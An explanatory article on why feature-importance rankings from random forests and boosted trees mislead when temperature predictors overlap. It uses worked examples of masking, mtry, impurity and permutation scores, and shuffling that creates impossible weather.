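# Why feature-importance rankings from ensemble models can mislead when weather predictors are strongly correlated

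## How tree ensembles rank predictors, and why temperatures overlap

A tree ensemble is a prediction model that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts observations into groups by a series of yes/no questions. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Researchers use both to predict disease, crop yields or electricity demand from the weather, and once a model predicts well, they usually want to know which weather variable mattered most. The software produces an importance ranking, which orders the predictors (the model's input variables, also called features) by a score of how much each contributes to the model's predictions or accuracy.

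Importance rankings are hard to interpret for weather data because a typical model includes average, maximum and minimum temperature, which rise and fall together. If minimum temperature ranks first and maximum temperature fourth, the order may reflect only which of these similar variables the algorithm happened to use, though a reader would naturally infer that warm nights are especially important.

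### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree starts with all the observations in one group, say 200 weeks of disease counts with the weather of each week. The algorithm splits this group in two with a single question, such as "was the minimum temperature above 23.5 °C?". To choose the question, it tries every predictor and every threshold, and keeps the combination that makes the outcomes inside the two new groups as similar as possible. For a numerical outcome, similar means low variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean.

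Suppose four weeks had minimum temperatures of 20, 22, 25 and 27 °C and case counts of 10, 12, 30 and 32. The variance of the counts is 101. A threshold of 23.5 °C gives the groups (10, 12) and (30, 32), each with a variance of 1, so the split removes 100 of the 101. A threshold of 21 °C would remove only about 40. The algorithm therefore splits at 23.5 °C and repeats the search inside each new group. According to Biau and Scornet's *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), a widely used R package stops splitting by default once a group holds fewer than five observations. For a new week, the tree predicts the mean outcome of the final group that week falls into.

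Suppose the maximum temperatures in the same four weeks were 29, 31, 34 and 35 °C. These values put the weeks in the same order, so a threshold of 32.5 °C produces the same two groups and the same reduction of 100. The algorithm must use one of two equally good splits, and nothing about the disease determines which one it uses.

Single trees are also unstable. A slight change to one observation can alter a tree's whole structure (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*). The random forest, introduced by the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001, addresses this by averaging several hundred trees and making them differ from one another in two ways.

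One way is to resample the data before growing each tree. The algorithm draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the n in the data set, so some appear several times and others never. The chance that all n draws miss a given observation is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 0.37 for large n, so each tree trains without roughly a third of the data. These are the tree's out-of-bag data, and they make it possible to estimate the forest's error without a separate test set. To do this, the algorithm predicts each observation using only the trees that did not train on it. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, cites evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set the size of the training set.

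The other way is that the algorithm considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split. The size of that subset is called mtry, and for numerical outcomes it usually defaults to about a third of the predictors. Restricting the choice makes the trees differ more, and averaging helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Breiman proved that, if the trees are right on average, a forest's expected squared error is at most the average error of its trees multiplied by the correlation between the errors of two trees. If the strongest predictor were available at every split, the trees would look much alike. With a small mtry, it is unavailable at many splits, and a near-copy takes its place if the data contain one.

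This substitution has little effect on prediction accuracy. Breiman compared forests given one randomly chosen predictor at each split with forests given several. Across a range of classification data sets, their error rates differed by less than one percentage point on average.

Boosting builds its trees in sequence instead. The first tree makes rough predictions, and each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain, often for thousands of rounds. A setting called the learning rate shrinks each tree's contribution so that no single one dominates. In *Machine learning methods reveal the temporal pattern of dengue incidence using meteorological factors*, Carvajal, Viacrusis and colleagues (2018) fitted both kinds of ensemble to dengue cases in Manila. They explain that a forest grows full-sized trees independently and averages away their variability, while boosting adds shallow trees that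 each correct the ones before.

### Scores and rankings

A forest of five hundred trees is too large for anyone to read. Breiman called forests "impenetrable" to simple interpretation and proposed importance scores as a first step towards understanding them. Each score summarises a predictor's role in the whole ensemble as one number. Two scores are standard for random forests. Impurity importance adds up the reductions in variance (like the 100 above) from all the splits on a predictor. Permutation importance is the rise in the model's prediction error after someone shuffles that predictor's values.

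A ranking then sorts the predictors by score and discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.05 give the same ranking as scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.05. This loss matters when predictors overlap, because near-copies tend to have close scores, and a small disturbance can reverse their order.

### Why the three temperatures overlap

Temperature predictors overlap partly because the daily average can be calculated from the maximum and minimum. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) *Guide to Climatological Practices* (2018) recommends using the mean of those two values. This is not the best statistical approximation, according to the guide, but every ordinary climatological station records both values, so the method allows comparison between stations. When a study's data follow this recommendation, the average adds no information beyond the maximum and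 minimum.

Not all data follow it. WMO (2017) notes in its guidelines on climate normals that different methods are in operational use. Sweden, for example, combines five readings a day, including the maximum and the minimum. The choice of method matters to climatologists but does little to separate the variables. *Estimating daily mean temperature from synoptic climate observations* (Ma and Guttorp, 2013) compared the simple average of maximum and minimum with the Swedish official mean for 2009 and found a typical gap of about 0.8 °C at Stockholm and 1.1 °C at Sundsvall. These gaps are small compared with the temperature difference between a Swedish winter and summer.

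To find how strongly an average temperature must correlate with the maximum and minimum it is computed from, suppose both have variance 1 and the correlation between them is r.

- The covariance of the maximum with the average of the two is (1 + r)/2.
- The variance of the average is also (1 + r)/2.
- A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, here 1 and √((1 + r)/2), which leaves √((1 + r)/2).

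If maximum and minimum temperature correlate at 0.80, each correlates with their average at √0.90, or about 0.95. Even if they were uncorrelated, each would correlate with the average at 0.71. Dai, Trenberth and Karl (1999), in *Effects of Clouds, Soil Moisture, Precipitation, and Water Vapor on Diurnal Temperature Range*, report similar measured correlations for summer days on a Kansas prairie, with 0.92 between mean and minimum temperature and 0.95 between mean and maximum.

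The seasonal cycle strengthens the correlation further. Days and nights are both warmer in summer, so all three temperatures rise and fall together in a data set that covers whole years. Suppose the season accounts for 80% of the variance of both maximum and minimum, and that their departures from the seasonal norm correlate at 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Subtracting the annual cycle, which the *Guide to Climatological Practices* suggests as a way to reduce dependence among observations, would reduce the correlation to 0.5. The average would still be correlated with the maximum and minimum because it is calculated from them.

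Researchers often also add lagged temperatures, those of earlier weeks, because mosquitoes and crops respond to weather with a delay. But warm spells persist and seasons change slowly, so last week's minimum is usually close to this week's. A model with three temperature measures, each for the current week and four earlier ones, has fifteen temperature columns but far fewer than fifteen separate pieces of information.

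### What still separates them

The daily temperature range is the difference between a day's maximum and minimum temperatures. If the two temperatures have the same variance, the range is uncorrelated with their average, which measures how warm the day was overall. When the correlation r between them is 0.80, the range has a variance of 2(1 − r) = 0.4, compared with 1 for either temperature, so its signal is modest but not negligible. In the Kansas summers, the range had a correlation of only 0.17 with the mean temperature.

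Cloud cover is the main influence on the daily temperature range. Penn State's *Clouds, Water Vapor, and Temperature* explains that cloudy days tend to be cooler than clear ones because clouds block sunlight, and cloudy nights tend to be warmer because clouds send infrared radiation towards the ground. Using reports from about 6,500 weather stations, Dai and colleagues found that clouds, with a smaller contribution from soil moisture and rain, cut the daily range by 25–50% over most land areas compared with clear days. Most of this reduction happens in the daytime, and the net effect on the night minimum was small except in high-latitude winters.

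The maximum therefore holds information about cloud that the minimum mostly lacks. In the Kansas data, cloud cover correlated at −0.49 with the maximum and only −0.19 with the minimum. The moisture content of the air correlated more strongly with the minimum (0.80) than with the maximum (0.52), even though water vapour warms days and nights alike and has little effect of its own on the range. So if a disease model ranks minimum temperature above maximum temperature, the reason could be warm nights or moist air, for which the minimum is the better proxy.

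### Accurate predictions, ambiguous credit

A model can predict well even when its predictors overlap. If two thermometers hang side by side, the model can use either one, or some of both, and its predictions will hardly change. But there is no clear way to say how much of the accuracy comes from each thermometer.

Breiman found this problem in the paper that introduced the method. In a diabetes data set with eight predictors, permutation scores ranked variable 2 first, variable 8 second and variable 6 third. A forest that used only variable 2 misclassified 29.7% of cases. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. A single rank cannot show both that the forest relied heavily on variable 8 and that it could have been nearly as accurate without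 it.

Simulated data allow a stricter check, because the right answer is known in advance. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann generated an outcome as the sum of four equally influential predictors plus a little noise, then raised the correlation between two of them in steps from 0 to 0.99 while keeping all four effects equal. The models continued to predict well, but the importance rankings changed. Once the correlation passed 0.5, permutation scores from a random forest put the correlated pair at the top, with an average rank of about 1.5 against 3.5 for the other two. Scores based on the rise in error when the model is retrained without a predictor tended towards the opposite order.

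Better software could not fully fix this problem. Scornet describes importance as "intrinsically ill-defined" when predictors depend on one another, meaning that there is no single true way to divide the credit among them. Each importance score uses its own rule for dividing it.

### The running example

A small invented case puts numbers on the problem. It has three temperatures, humidity and an outcome such as weekly disease cases, all scaled to a variance of 1, with these correlations:

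| | Average | Maximum | Minimum | Humidity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Maximum temperature | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Minimum temperature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Humidity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The simplest kind of prediction is a weighted sum of the predictors. With this method, one temperature explains 0.7² = 49% of the outcome's variance and humidity explains a further 0.4² = 16%, for a total of 65%. Adding the second and third temperatures raises the total by 3.5 percentage points, to 68.5%.

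The weights, however, can be very different. With one temperature in the formula, say the maximum, its weight is 0.7. With all three, each gets 0.7/(1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.25. The temperature parts of the two formulas correlate at 0.97, so the predictions are almost the same every week, even though the maximum has all the temperature weight in the first formula and only a third of it in the second. Trees split on predictors instead of weighting them, but they can also make similar predictions from different temperatures. With an mtry of 2, the random draw leaves out any given temperature at half of all splits but always includes at least one of the three.

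The example simplifies real weather in two ways. First, its equal correlations make the three temperatures interchangeable, so any order among them in a ranking must come from chance or from the algorithm, whereas real temperatures differ in what they reveal about cloud and moisture. The average temperature here also has to be a separate measurement, which is closer to Swedish practice. An average computed from the maximum and minimum, which are correlated at 0.9, would correlate with each at 0.97 instead and add no information to them. Second, the example treats humidity as unrelated to the temperatures, which is the larger departure from reality, given the correlations of 0.80 and 0.52 in Kansas. It does this to include one predictor whose 16% could not be credited to any other.

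## Impurity importance: how splits share out credit

Impurity is how mixed the outcomes in a group are, which for numerical outcomes means their variance. The algorithm already calculates the reduction in variance at every split as it grows the trees, so impurity importance takes almost no extra time to compute, which helps to explain its wide use. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* (Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was the default at the time in both scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and R's random forest package.

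### The formula

A group of observations that a tree splits is called a node. The reduction in variance from one split is

ΔV = V(node) − s₁ × V(left group) − s₂ × V(right group),

where V is the variance of the outcome, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the node's observations that go left and right. The importance of a predictor in one tree is

Importance = sum of p × ΔV over all the nodes split on that predictor,

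where p is the share of the tree's training observations that reach the node. The forest's score is the average over its trees. Because of the factor p, a split of all 200 weeks counts twenty times as much as an equally sharp split of a group of ten.

In the example of four weeks with 10, 12, 30 and 32 cases, the first split gives minimum temperature a credit of 100. If the tree then separates 10 from 12 and 30 from 32, each split removes a variance of 1 from half of the data, for a credit of 0.5. If both of these splits use maximum temperature, the scores are 100 for minimum temperature and 1 for maximum temperature. But the two temperatures tie at every split here, so the tree could have used them the other way round, which would have given minimum temperature a score of 1 and maximum temperature a score of 100.

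Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the same point with two identical yes/no predictors. Once a model has one of them, the other adds nothing, yet both can receive positive scores in a random forest. The sizes of these scores depend on how the software breaks ties and randomises its choices. They conclude that impurity importance does not estimate any single property of the population the data came from.

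### When two splits are nearly equal

Real predictors rarely tie exactly, but a near-tie has much the same effect. Suppose a node holds 200 weeks, half with 10 cases each and half with 30, so the variance is 100. The best split on maximum temperature, at 32 °C, puts 100 weeks on the hot side, including 90 of the high-count weeks. The best split on average temperature, at 27 °C, also puts 100 weeks on the warm side, but includes 89 of the high-count weeks. The first split reduces the variance by 64 and the second by 60.84. The algorithm therefore splits on maximum temperature and credits it with the full 64, and average temperature gets no credit from this split.

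The average could still earn credit further down the tree, but it has little left to explain. Suppose the two thresholds classify only six weeks differently. Three are hot by the maximum and cool by the average, and two of these have high counts. The other three are cool by the maximum and hot by the average, and one of these has a high count. Splitting both groups again at an average of 27 °C only separates these six weeks from the rest, which earns the average a credit of 0.67.

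If one or two weeks had been different and the average had narrowly won the first split, the average would have scored about 61 and the maximum about 4. The four final groups and the predictions would be the same, but the ranking would be reversed.

Sutera's thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) uses the term masking for cases where several splits reduce impurity by roughly the same amount, but one is always slightly better, so the algorithm never selects the others. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) points out that a masked predictor can look irrelevant and then become very relevant when the predictor masking it is removed. Masking does not reduce the tree's accuracy, so the analyst cannot detect it from the error rate.

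An older definition, proposed by Breiman and colleagues in 1984, avoided this problem. At every split, it found the closest imitation of that split on each of the other predictors and credited each predictor with the reduction its imitation would have achieved. Under this rule, average temperature would have scored about 61 in the example, even though the tree did not use it at the first split. Louppe's thesis *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that forests use the simpler formula because their randomness already weakens masking.

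### How mtry spreads the credit

Masking weakens when the random draw of candidates leaves out the best predictor. Suppose that at the first split the maximum is always slightly better than the average, the average slightly better than the minimum, and all three better than humidity. The table gives the percentage of trees that split first on each predictor, for each possible value of mtry, the number of candidates drawn.

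| mtry | Maximum | Average | Minimum | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an mtry of 2, for example, there are six possible pairs of candidates. The split uses the maximum in all three pairs that contain it, the average in the two pairs that contain it but not the maximum, and the minimum only when it is paired with humidity.

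These percentages depend on how the predictors rank, not on the margins between them. At an mtry of 2, the maximum is chosen in half the trees whether its split is 1% or 30% better than the average's. Margins matter only because each tree trains on a different resample of the data. If the lead is very small, many resamples reverse it, and the two predictors are chosen more equally.

Sutera's thesis shows that adding irrelevant predictors weakens masking when mtry is fixed. If the data also contained four columns of random numbers, an mtry of 2 would give 28 possible pairs. The split would use the maximum temperature in seven of them and the average in six, so the ratio between the two would fall from 3:2 to 7:6. Columns unrelated to the disease can therefore change the relative scores of two temperatures.

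When mtry is 1, predictors do not compete for splits, because the algorithm must use whichever one it draws. For this case, Louppe proved that a predictor scores zero only if it is uninformative both alone and in combination with others, and that useless predictors do not affect the scores of the rest. The proof assumes categorical predictors, unlimited data and infinitely many full-depth trees in which each split creates one branch per category.

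The guarantee is weaker for larger values of mtry, because the algorithm may never select some informative predictors. According to *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021), a positive score is then certain only for a predictor with information that none of the others contain. An average temperature calculated from the maximum and minimum has no such information, so it could score close to zero despite being an excellent predictor of disease by itself.

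### What the scores add up to

The division of credit may be arbitrary, but the total is not. Scornet proved that, for any tree,

variance of the outcome = sum of all the importance scores + the tree's mean squared error on its training data.

This holds because each split's credit equals the variance it removes, and the variance left after all the splits is the error. In the four-week example, the scores of 100 and 1 add up to the full variance of 101, so the error is zero. The sum of the scores divided by the outcome's variance is the share of variance that the tree explains in its training data.

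The individual scores also have a clear meaning when the predictors are independent and their effects are additive, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the value of another. Scornet showed that each score then approaches the variance of that predictor's own effect as the sample grows, provided the trees stop while their final groups are still large. If two predictors have equal variance and one has twice the effect, its score is four times as high. Every tree's scores approach the same values, and averaging many trees only reduces random error.

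The effects of weather predictors may not be additive. For example, mosquitoes may need both warmth and standing water, so that rain has little effect in cold weeks. Scornet studied an outcome proportional to the product of two independent predictors. After two levels of splits, a tree has the same four groups whichever predictor it starts with. But the predictor used second gets 25% more credit, although both play identical roles in the outcome. Averaging over many trees can even out this difference.

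Scornet also warns against using the scores of fully grown trees, which keep splitting until each final group holds one observation. Such a tree has no training error, so its scores must add up to the entire variance of the outcome, including noise that no predictor could explain. The last splits only fit that noise, but they still count toward the scores. As one remedy, Zhou and Hooker proposed in 2021 calculating the reductions in variance on data that the trees did not train on.

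### What correlation does to the scores

To study dependence, Scornet used a model with three predictors:

outcome = X₁ + X₂ + α × X₃ + noise.

X₁ and X₂ are positively correlated, and X₃ is independent of both. All three are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and α is the size of X₃'s effect.

Splitting on X₁ at its midpoint also largely separates high values of X₂ from low ones, because the two rise together. X₁ therefore gets the credit for both effects. The split reduces the variance by 1/4, compared with 1/16 for a split on the independent predictor X₃ when it has the same direct effect, so the algorithm splits on X₃ first only if X₃'s effect is more than twice that of X₁ or X₂. If X₁ and X₂ were negatively correlated, their effects would partly cancel, and the algorithm would tend to favour X₃.

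The joint score of X₁ and X₂ is still well defined. It approaches the variance of their sum, which exceeds the sum of their separate variances because it includes their covariance. The formula does not assign this extra variance to either predictor.

Trees can therefore divide the joint score in very different ways. Scornet constructed two trees that both follow the splitting rule exactly, one using X₁ for all its early splits and the other using X₂. When the correlation is about 0.94, X₁ gets 98% of the pair's credit in one tree and 2% in the other. Scornet advises against judging a predictor by a single tree and recommends averaging over many shallow trees in the hope that random candidate selection will balance the scores.

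### The running example

Suppose the outcome in the running example is a weighted sum of the four predictors plus noise. Humidity is unrelated to the temperatures, so Scornet's result for independent groups applies, at least approximately. Humidity should score about 0.16, and the three temperatures' scores should add up to about 0.525. Because the temperatures are interchangeable, each should get about 0.175 in a large, well-fitted forest.

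Many programs rescale the scores to add up to 1. A bar chart would then show the three temperature predictors at about 26% each and humidity at 23%. A reader could conclude that humidity matters almost as much as temperature, although temperature explains more than three times as much of the variance.

The number of temperatures in the model causes this. The table repeats the calculation for one to four temperatures, all with the same correlations.

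| Temperatures in the model | Variance they explain together | Score of each temperature | Score of humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.132 | 0.16 |

If a fourth temperature were added, such as last week's minimum, humidity would rank first, even though the temperatures together would explain slightly more than before. An analyst who adds lagged temperatures to be thorough can therefore push every temperature down the ranking.

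The equal scores of 0.175 are also idealized. In any real data set, chance gives one temperature a slightly better split at the top of many trees, and its score rises at the expense of the other two. Each temperature scores only 0.015 more than humidity, so a small shift could put one of them below it. If the trees were fully grown, the scores would add up to 1 instead of 0.685, and the additional 0.315, about twice humidity's proper score, would be credit for fitting noise.

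### When predictors with no effect rank first

Correlation can divide credit among useful predictors, and it can also give the highest scores to predictors with no effect of their own. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated such cases in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*. Each simulated data set had 1,000 observations and five predictors. The outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus random noise with a variance of 1, so the other three were "noise predictors": changing them alone would not change the outcome. They fitted random forests with an mtry of 2 and averaged the impurity scores over 1,000 runs for each of three correlation patterns.

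The two real predictors, X₁ and X₂, scored highest when all five predictors were independent and when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when the correlation between X₁ and X₂ was only 0.5 and all other pairs stayed at 0.8, the three noise predictors scored higher than both of them.

The predictors' correlations with the outcome explain why. In the third pattern, X₁ has a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome, which comes from its own effect and part of the effect of X₂. A noise predictor has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome because it is strongly related to both X₁ and X₂, so it is the better choice for a first split. When every pair of predictors is correlated at 0.8, the correlation with the outcome is 0.84 for X₁ and 0.75 for a noise predictor, so the real predictors are the better choice.

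The same could happen with temperature. If hot days and warm nights each affected a disease separately but were only moderately correlated, a third temperature variable that closely followed both could rank above them in importance.

More data may not solve the problem. In simulations with 250 runs per setting, Fröhlich and colleagues included a case where two real predictors had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with the same noise predictor. With 100 continuous predictors and little random noise, the forests explained 85% of the variance in new data when trained on 500 observations and 89% when trained on 5,000. But a measure of how well the importance scores separated real from noise predictors, where 1 is perfect, was 0.417 at both sample sizes, which is the value produced when the noise predictor ranks first and the two real ones rank second and third.

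Even with strong correlation, the scores separated real from noise predictors almost perfectly when there was only one real predictor, or when the two real ones belonged to separate correlated groups. They failed when one noise predictor could stand in for two real ones at once. The researchers' remedy reweights the observations at each split to remove the correlation.

### The bias towards predictors with many possible splits

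Impurity importance also favours predictors that offer many places to split, a bias that does not depend on correlation. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using a yes/no outcome and five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Each simulated data set had 120 observations, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

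In one experiment, none of the predictors was related to the outcome, so they should all have scored about the same. Impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. In another experiment, only the two-category predictor was informative, with a 30% chance of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify this predictor, whose average score was only slightly higher than when it was uninformative.

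The algorithm keeps the best split it finds for each predictor, so a predictor with more possible splits has more chances of a lucky result. A predictor with two categories allows one split. Four unordered categories can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and twenty can be divided in more than half a million. A continuous predictor with 120 different values allows 119 splits. If a useless split had a 5% chance of looking good by accident, seven independent attempts would have a 30% chance of producing at least one. Possible splits of the same predictor are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of attempts.

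Suppose a disease model contains temperature and a variable for whether a flood occurred that week. Over 200 weeks, temperature may allow nearly 200 splits, while the flood variable allows one. A tree can also split on temperature repeatedly along the same branch, but it can split on the flood variable only once, because every week in each resulting group then has the same flood value. Temperature can therefore gain more importance from fitting noise, especially in deep trees. If floods rank below three temperature variables, that is weak evidence that floods matter little. The bias matters much less when comparing the temperature variables with each other, because they usually allow about the same number of splits.

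Parr and colleagues added a column of random numbers to data on New York apartment listings and trained a forest to predict how much interest each listing attracted. By impurity importance, the random column ranked above the number of bedrooms and the number of bathrooms. Both counts take only a few values, whereas the random numbers offered a new place to split at almost every listing.

Strobl and colleagues recommended a different kind of forest, which chooses the predictor for each split using a statistical test that accounts for how many categories each predictor has. It also trains each tree on a sample drawn without replacement, because drawing with replacement creates false associations that are stronger for predictors with more categories. With both changes, the forest selected uninformative predictors about equally often. The changes correct the bias toward predictors with many possible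 splits, but the forest would still divide credit among three overlapping temperatures.

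## Permutation importance: why overlap can lower or raise a score

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when a predictor's values are shuffled. It works for any kind of model. Analysts usually compute it on data the model did not train on, so splits that only fitted noise add little to a predictor's score.

Overlap between predictors can lower or raise this score. When a model uses three overlapping temperatures to predict disease, shuffling one of them barely reduces its accuracy, because the other two still provide similar information. But shuffling also creates combinations of weather that never occur, and a tree ensemble can predict badly for them. The extra errors make the shuffled temperature look more important than it is.

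### How to calculate the score

The tree that splits weeks at a minimum temperature of 23.5 °C predicts 11 cases for cooler weeks and 31 for warmer ones. Suppose four new weeks have minimum temperatures of 20, 22, 25 and 27 °C and case counts of 10, 12, 30 and 32. Each prediction is wrong by one case, so the mean squared error is 1.

Shuffling the temperatures might give the same four weeks values of 25, 20, 27 and 22 °C. The tree then predicts 31, 11, 31 and 11 cases, and the mean squared error rises to 221. The score from this shuffle is 220, and the average over all 24 possible orders is 200. Maximum temperature scores zero because the tree does not use it, even if it would have given an equally good split.

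For a random forest, the usual formula is

Importance of X = average over all trees of (error with X shuffled − error with X intact),

where both errors come from the tree's out-of-bag data. For boosted trees and other models, the analyst can shuffle a column of a separate test set and compare the errors of the whole model.

Some software also divides the forest's score by its standard error, which can change the ranking. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues found in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) that these scaled scores grew with the number of trees. The scaled scores were also higher for correlated predictors when no predictor affected the outcome. The unscaled scores had almost no such bias.

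The unscaled score has a mathematical guarantee, but it does not cover overlapping predictors. In *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, Ramosaj and Pauly (2019) proved that, as the sample grows, a forest's average score approaches the score that the true relationship between the predictors and the outcome would give. They also proved that a useless predictor scores zero on average at any sample size. Their proof requires the predictors to be independent, because shuffling a predictor breaks its link with the other predictors as well as with the outcome.

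### Why near-copies lower each other's scores

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, calculated the score for a model that has learned the true relationship exactly. If the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one for each predictor, plus noise, then

Importance of X = 2 × variance of X's effect.

The factor of 2 appears because shuffling removes the right value and also inserts a wrong one. In the four-week example, the tree's predictions of 11, 11, 31 and 31 have a variance of 100, and the average score was 200, twice the variance.

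If the effects are linear and a predictor has a variance of 1, its score is twice the square of its weight in the prediction formula. Overlap matters because it changes the weights. Suppose p normally distributed predictors each have a correlation of τ with the outcome and c with one another. They are interchangeable, so they all have the same weight, w. Each predictor's correlation with the outcome comes partly from its own weight and partly from the p − 1 others that move with it:

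τ = w + (p − 1) × c × w.

Solving for w and doubling its square gives the result of Gregorutti and colleagues:

I = 2 × (τ / (1 − c + pc))².

The table applies this formula to the running example, where τ is 0.7 and c is 0.9 for the temperatures. Humidity is independent of them and has a weight of 0.4, so its score is always 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

| Temperatures in the model | Weight of each | Score of each temperature | Score of humidity | Score of all temperatures shuffled together |
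|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.06 |

With one temperature predictor in the model, temperature scores three times as high as humidity. Adding a second temperature predictor puts humidity first, even though the model now predicts slightly better from temperature than before. With three temperature predictors, humidity scores more than twice as high as any of them. Shuffling all three as a group, with each week's values kept together, gives a score of 1.05, which shows that temperature still matters most.

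With two temperature predictors, humidity ranks first whenever their correlation is above 0.75, so the correlation does not have to be as high as 0.9.

In the same example, impurity importance ranks the three temperatures first by a narrow margin, because each gets about a third of their joint score. Permutation importance depends on the square of the weight, so a predictor with about a third of the weight gets only about a ninth of the score it would get with the full weight. The two standard measures can therefore rank temperature and humidity in opposite orders, even with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model.

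Toloşi and Lengauer had already observed this pattern in experiments published in 2011 as *Classification with correlated features*. Strong predictors in a correlated group could score below a weaker predictor, and the scores depended on the size of the group. The formula explains both findings. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing a predictor's near-copies before measuring its importance.

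Gregorutti and colleagues also checked the formula against random forests of 1,000 trees. They simulated two predictors that each had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, and varied the correlation between the predictors from 0 to 1. As that correlation rose, the forests' average scores over 100 simulations fell as the formula predicts. They then fixed the correlation between predictors at 0.5 and increased the number of predictors from 2 to 62. The scores again followed the formula, which predicts that each predictor's score falls from 0.44 to 0.001.

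These low scores can lead an analyst to discard the best predictors. In another simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, the two predictors most closely related to the outcome had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent predictors were somewhat less closely related to the outcome. The two strongest predictors scored below the other four. Once the procedure had removed one of the two, the other ranked first. The researchers therefore recommend recalculating the scores after each removal.

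Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose warmth and rain both increase mosquito numbers, but warm weeks tend to be dry. The lack of rain then partly hides the benefit of warmth. If warmth and rain each have a correlation of 0.3 with mosquito numbers and −0.5 with each other, the formula gives each a score of 0.72, compared with 0.18 if they were independent. The model must put large weights on both to separate their effects, so shuffling either one causes large errors.

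### Low compared with what?

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) shows that overlap has no direct effect on permutation importance in linear regression, where the score depends only on a predictor's weight and variance. This result seems to contradict Gregorutti and colleagues.

Both results are correct because the two analyses hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each predictor's correlation with the outcome, so the weights must shrink as the overlap grows. Bladen and colleagues fix the weights, so each predictor's correlation with the outcome changes.

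In the running example, three temperatures with weights of 0.25 each score 0.125, whatever their mutual correlation. If they were independent, each would have a correlation of 0.25 with the outcome. At a mutual correlation of 0.9, that rises to 0.7. The score of 0.125 is exactly right for a weight of 0.25, but very low for a predictor that explains 49% of the variance by itself.

Many simulation studies keep the weights fixed while increasing the correlation between predictors. A perfectly fitted linear model would give the same scores at every level of correlation, so any rise in a model's scores must come from how it learned from the data.

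### Shuffling creates impossible weather

Suppose a town's daily maximum temperature has a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C, and its daily minimum has a mean of 6 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C. On every real day, the minimum is below the maximum, but shuffling the minimums pairs each day's maximum with the minimum from another day chosen at random.

If both temperatures are normally distributed, the maximum minus the shuffled minimum has a mean of 9 °C and a standard deviation of √(8² + 7²), or about 10.6 °C. The result is negative in about 20% of rows, meaning the night's lowest temperature is above the day's highest.

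Many other rows are physically possible but very unusual. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two temperatures, about 95% of real days would have a daily range between 2 and 16 °C, but fewer than half of the shuffled rows would. The model has to predict disease for days with a maximum of 28 °C and a minimum of −4 °C, although it has never trained on anything similar, so the results depend on how it extrapolates.

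Shuffling only among plausible values, or retraining the model without the predictor, avoids most of this extrapolation. However, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffling can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated predictors, and *TRIP* (2025) notes that repeated retraining can require too much computation.

### How trees predict where they have no data

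Suppose that only the maximum temperature affects a disease, with 40 cases in hot weeks and 10 in cool weeks. The minimum is nearly always high when the maximum is high, so some trees in a forest will split on the minimum and still predict well.

If half the trees use the maximum temperature and half use the minimum, every tree correctly predicts 40 cases in a hot week, when both temperatures are high. If shuffling then gives that week the minimum from a cool night, the trees that use the maximum still predict 40 cases, but the others predict 10, so the forest's average falls to 25. This error of 15 cases gives the minimum a positive score, even though it has no effect on the number of cases.

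Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, demonstrated this with a simulated outcome that equalled one predictor, x₁, plus a little noise. A second predictor, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained forests on 200 observations and averaged the results of 100 simulations.

On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the training data form a narrow band along the diagonal. Inside this band, the forest's predictions depended on x₁, as they should. In the two empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both.

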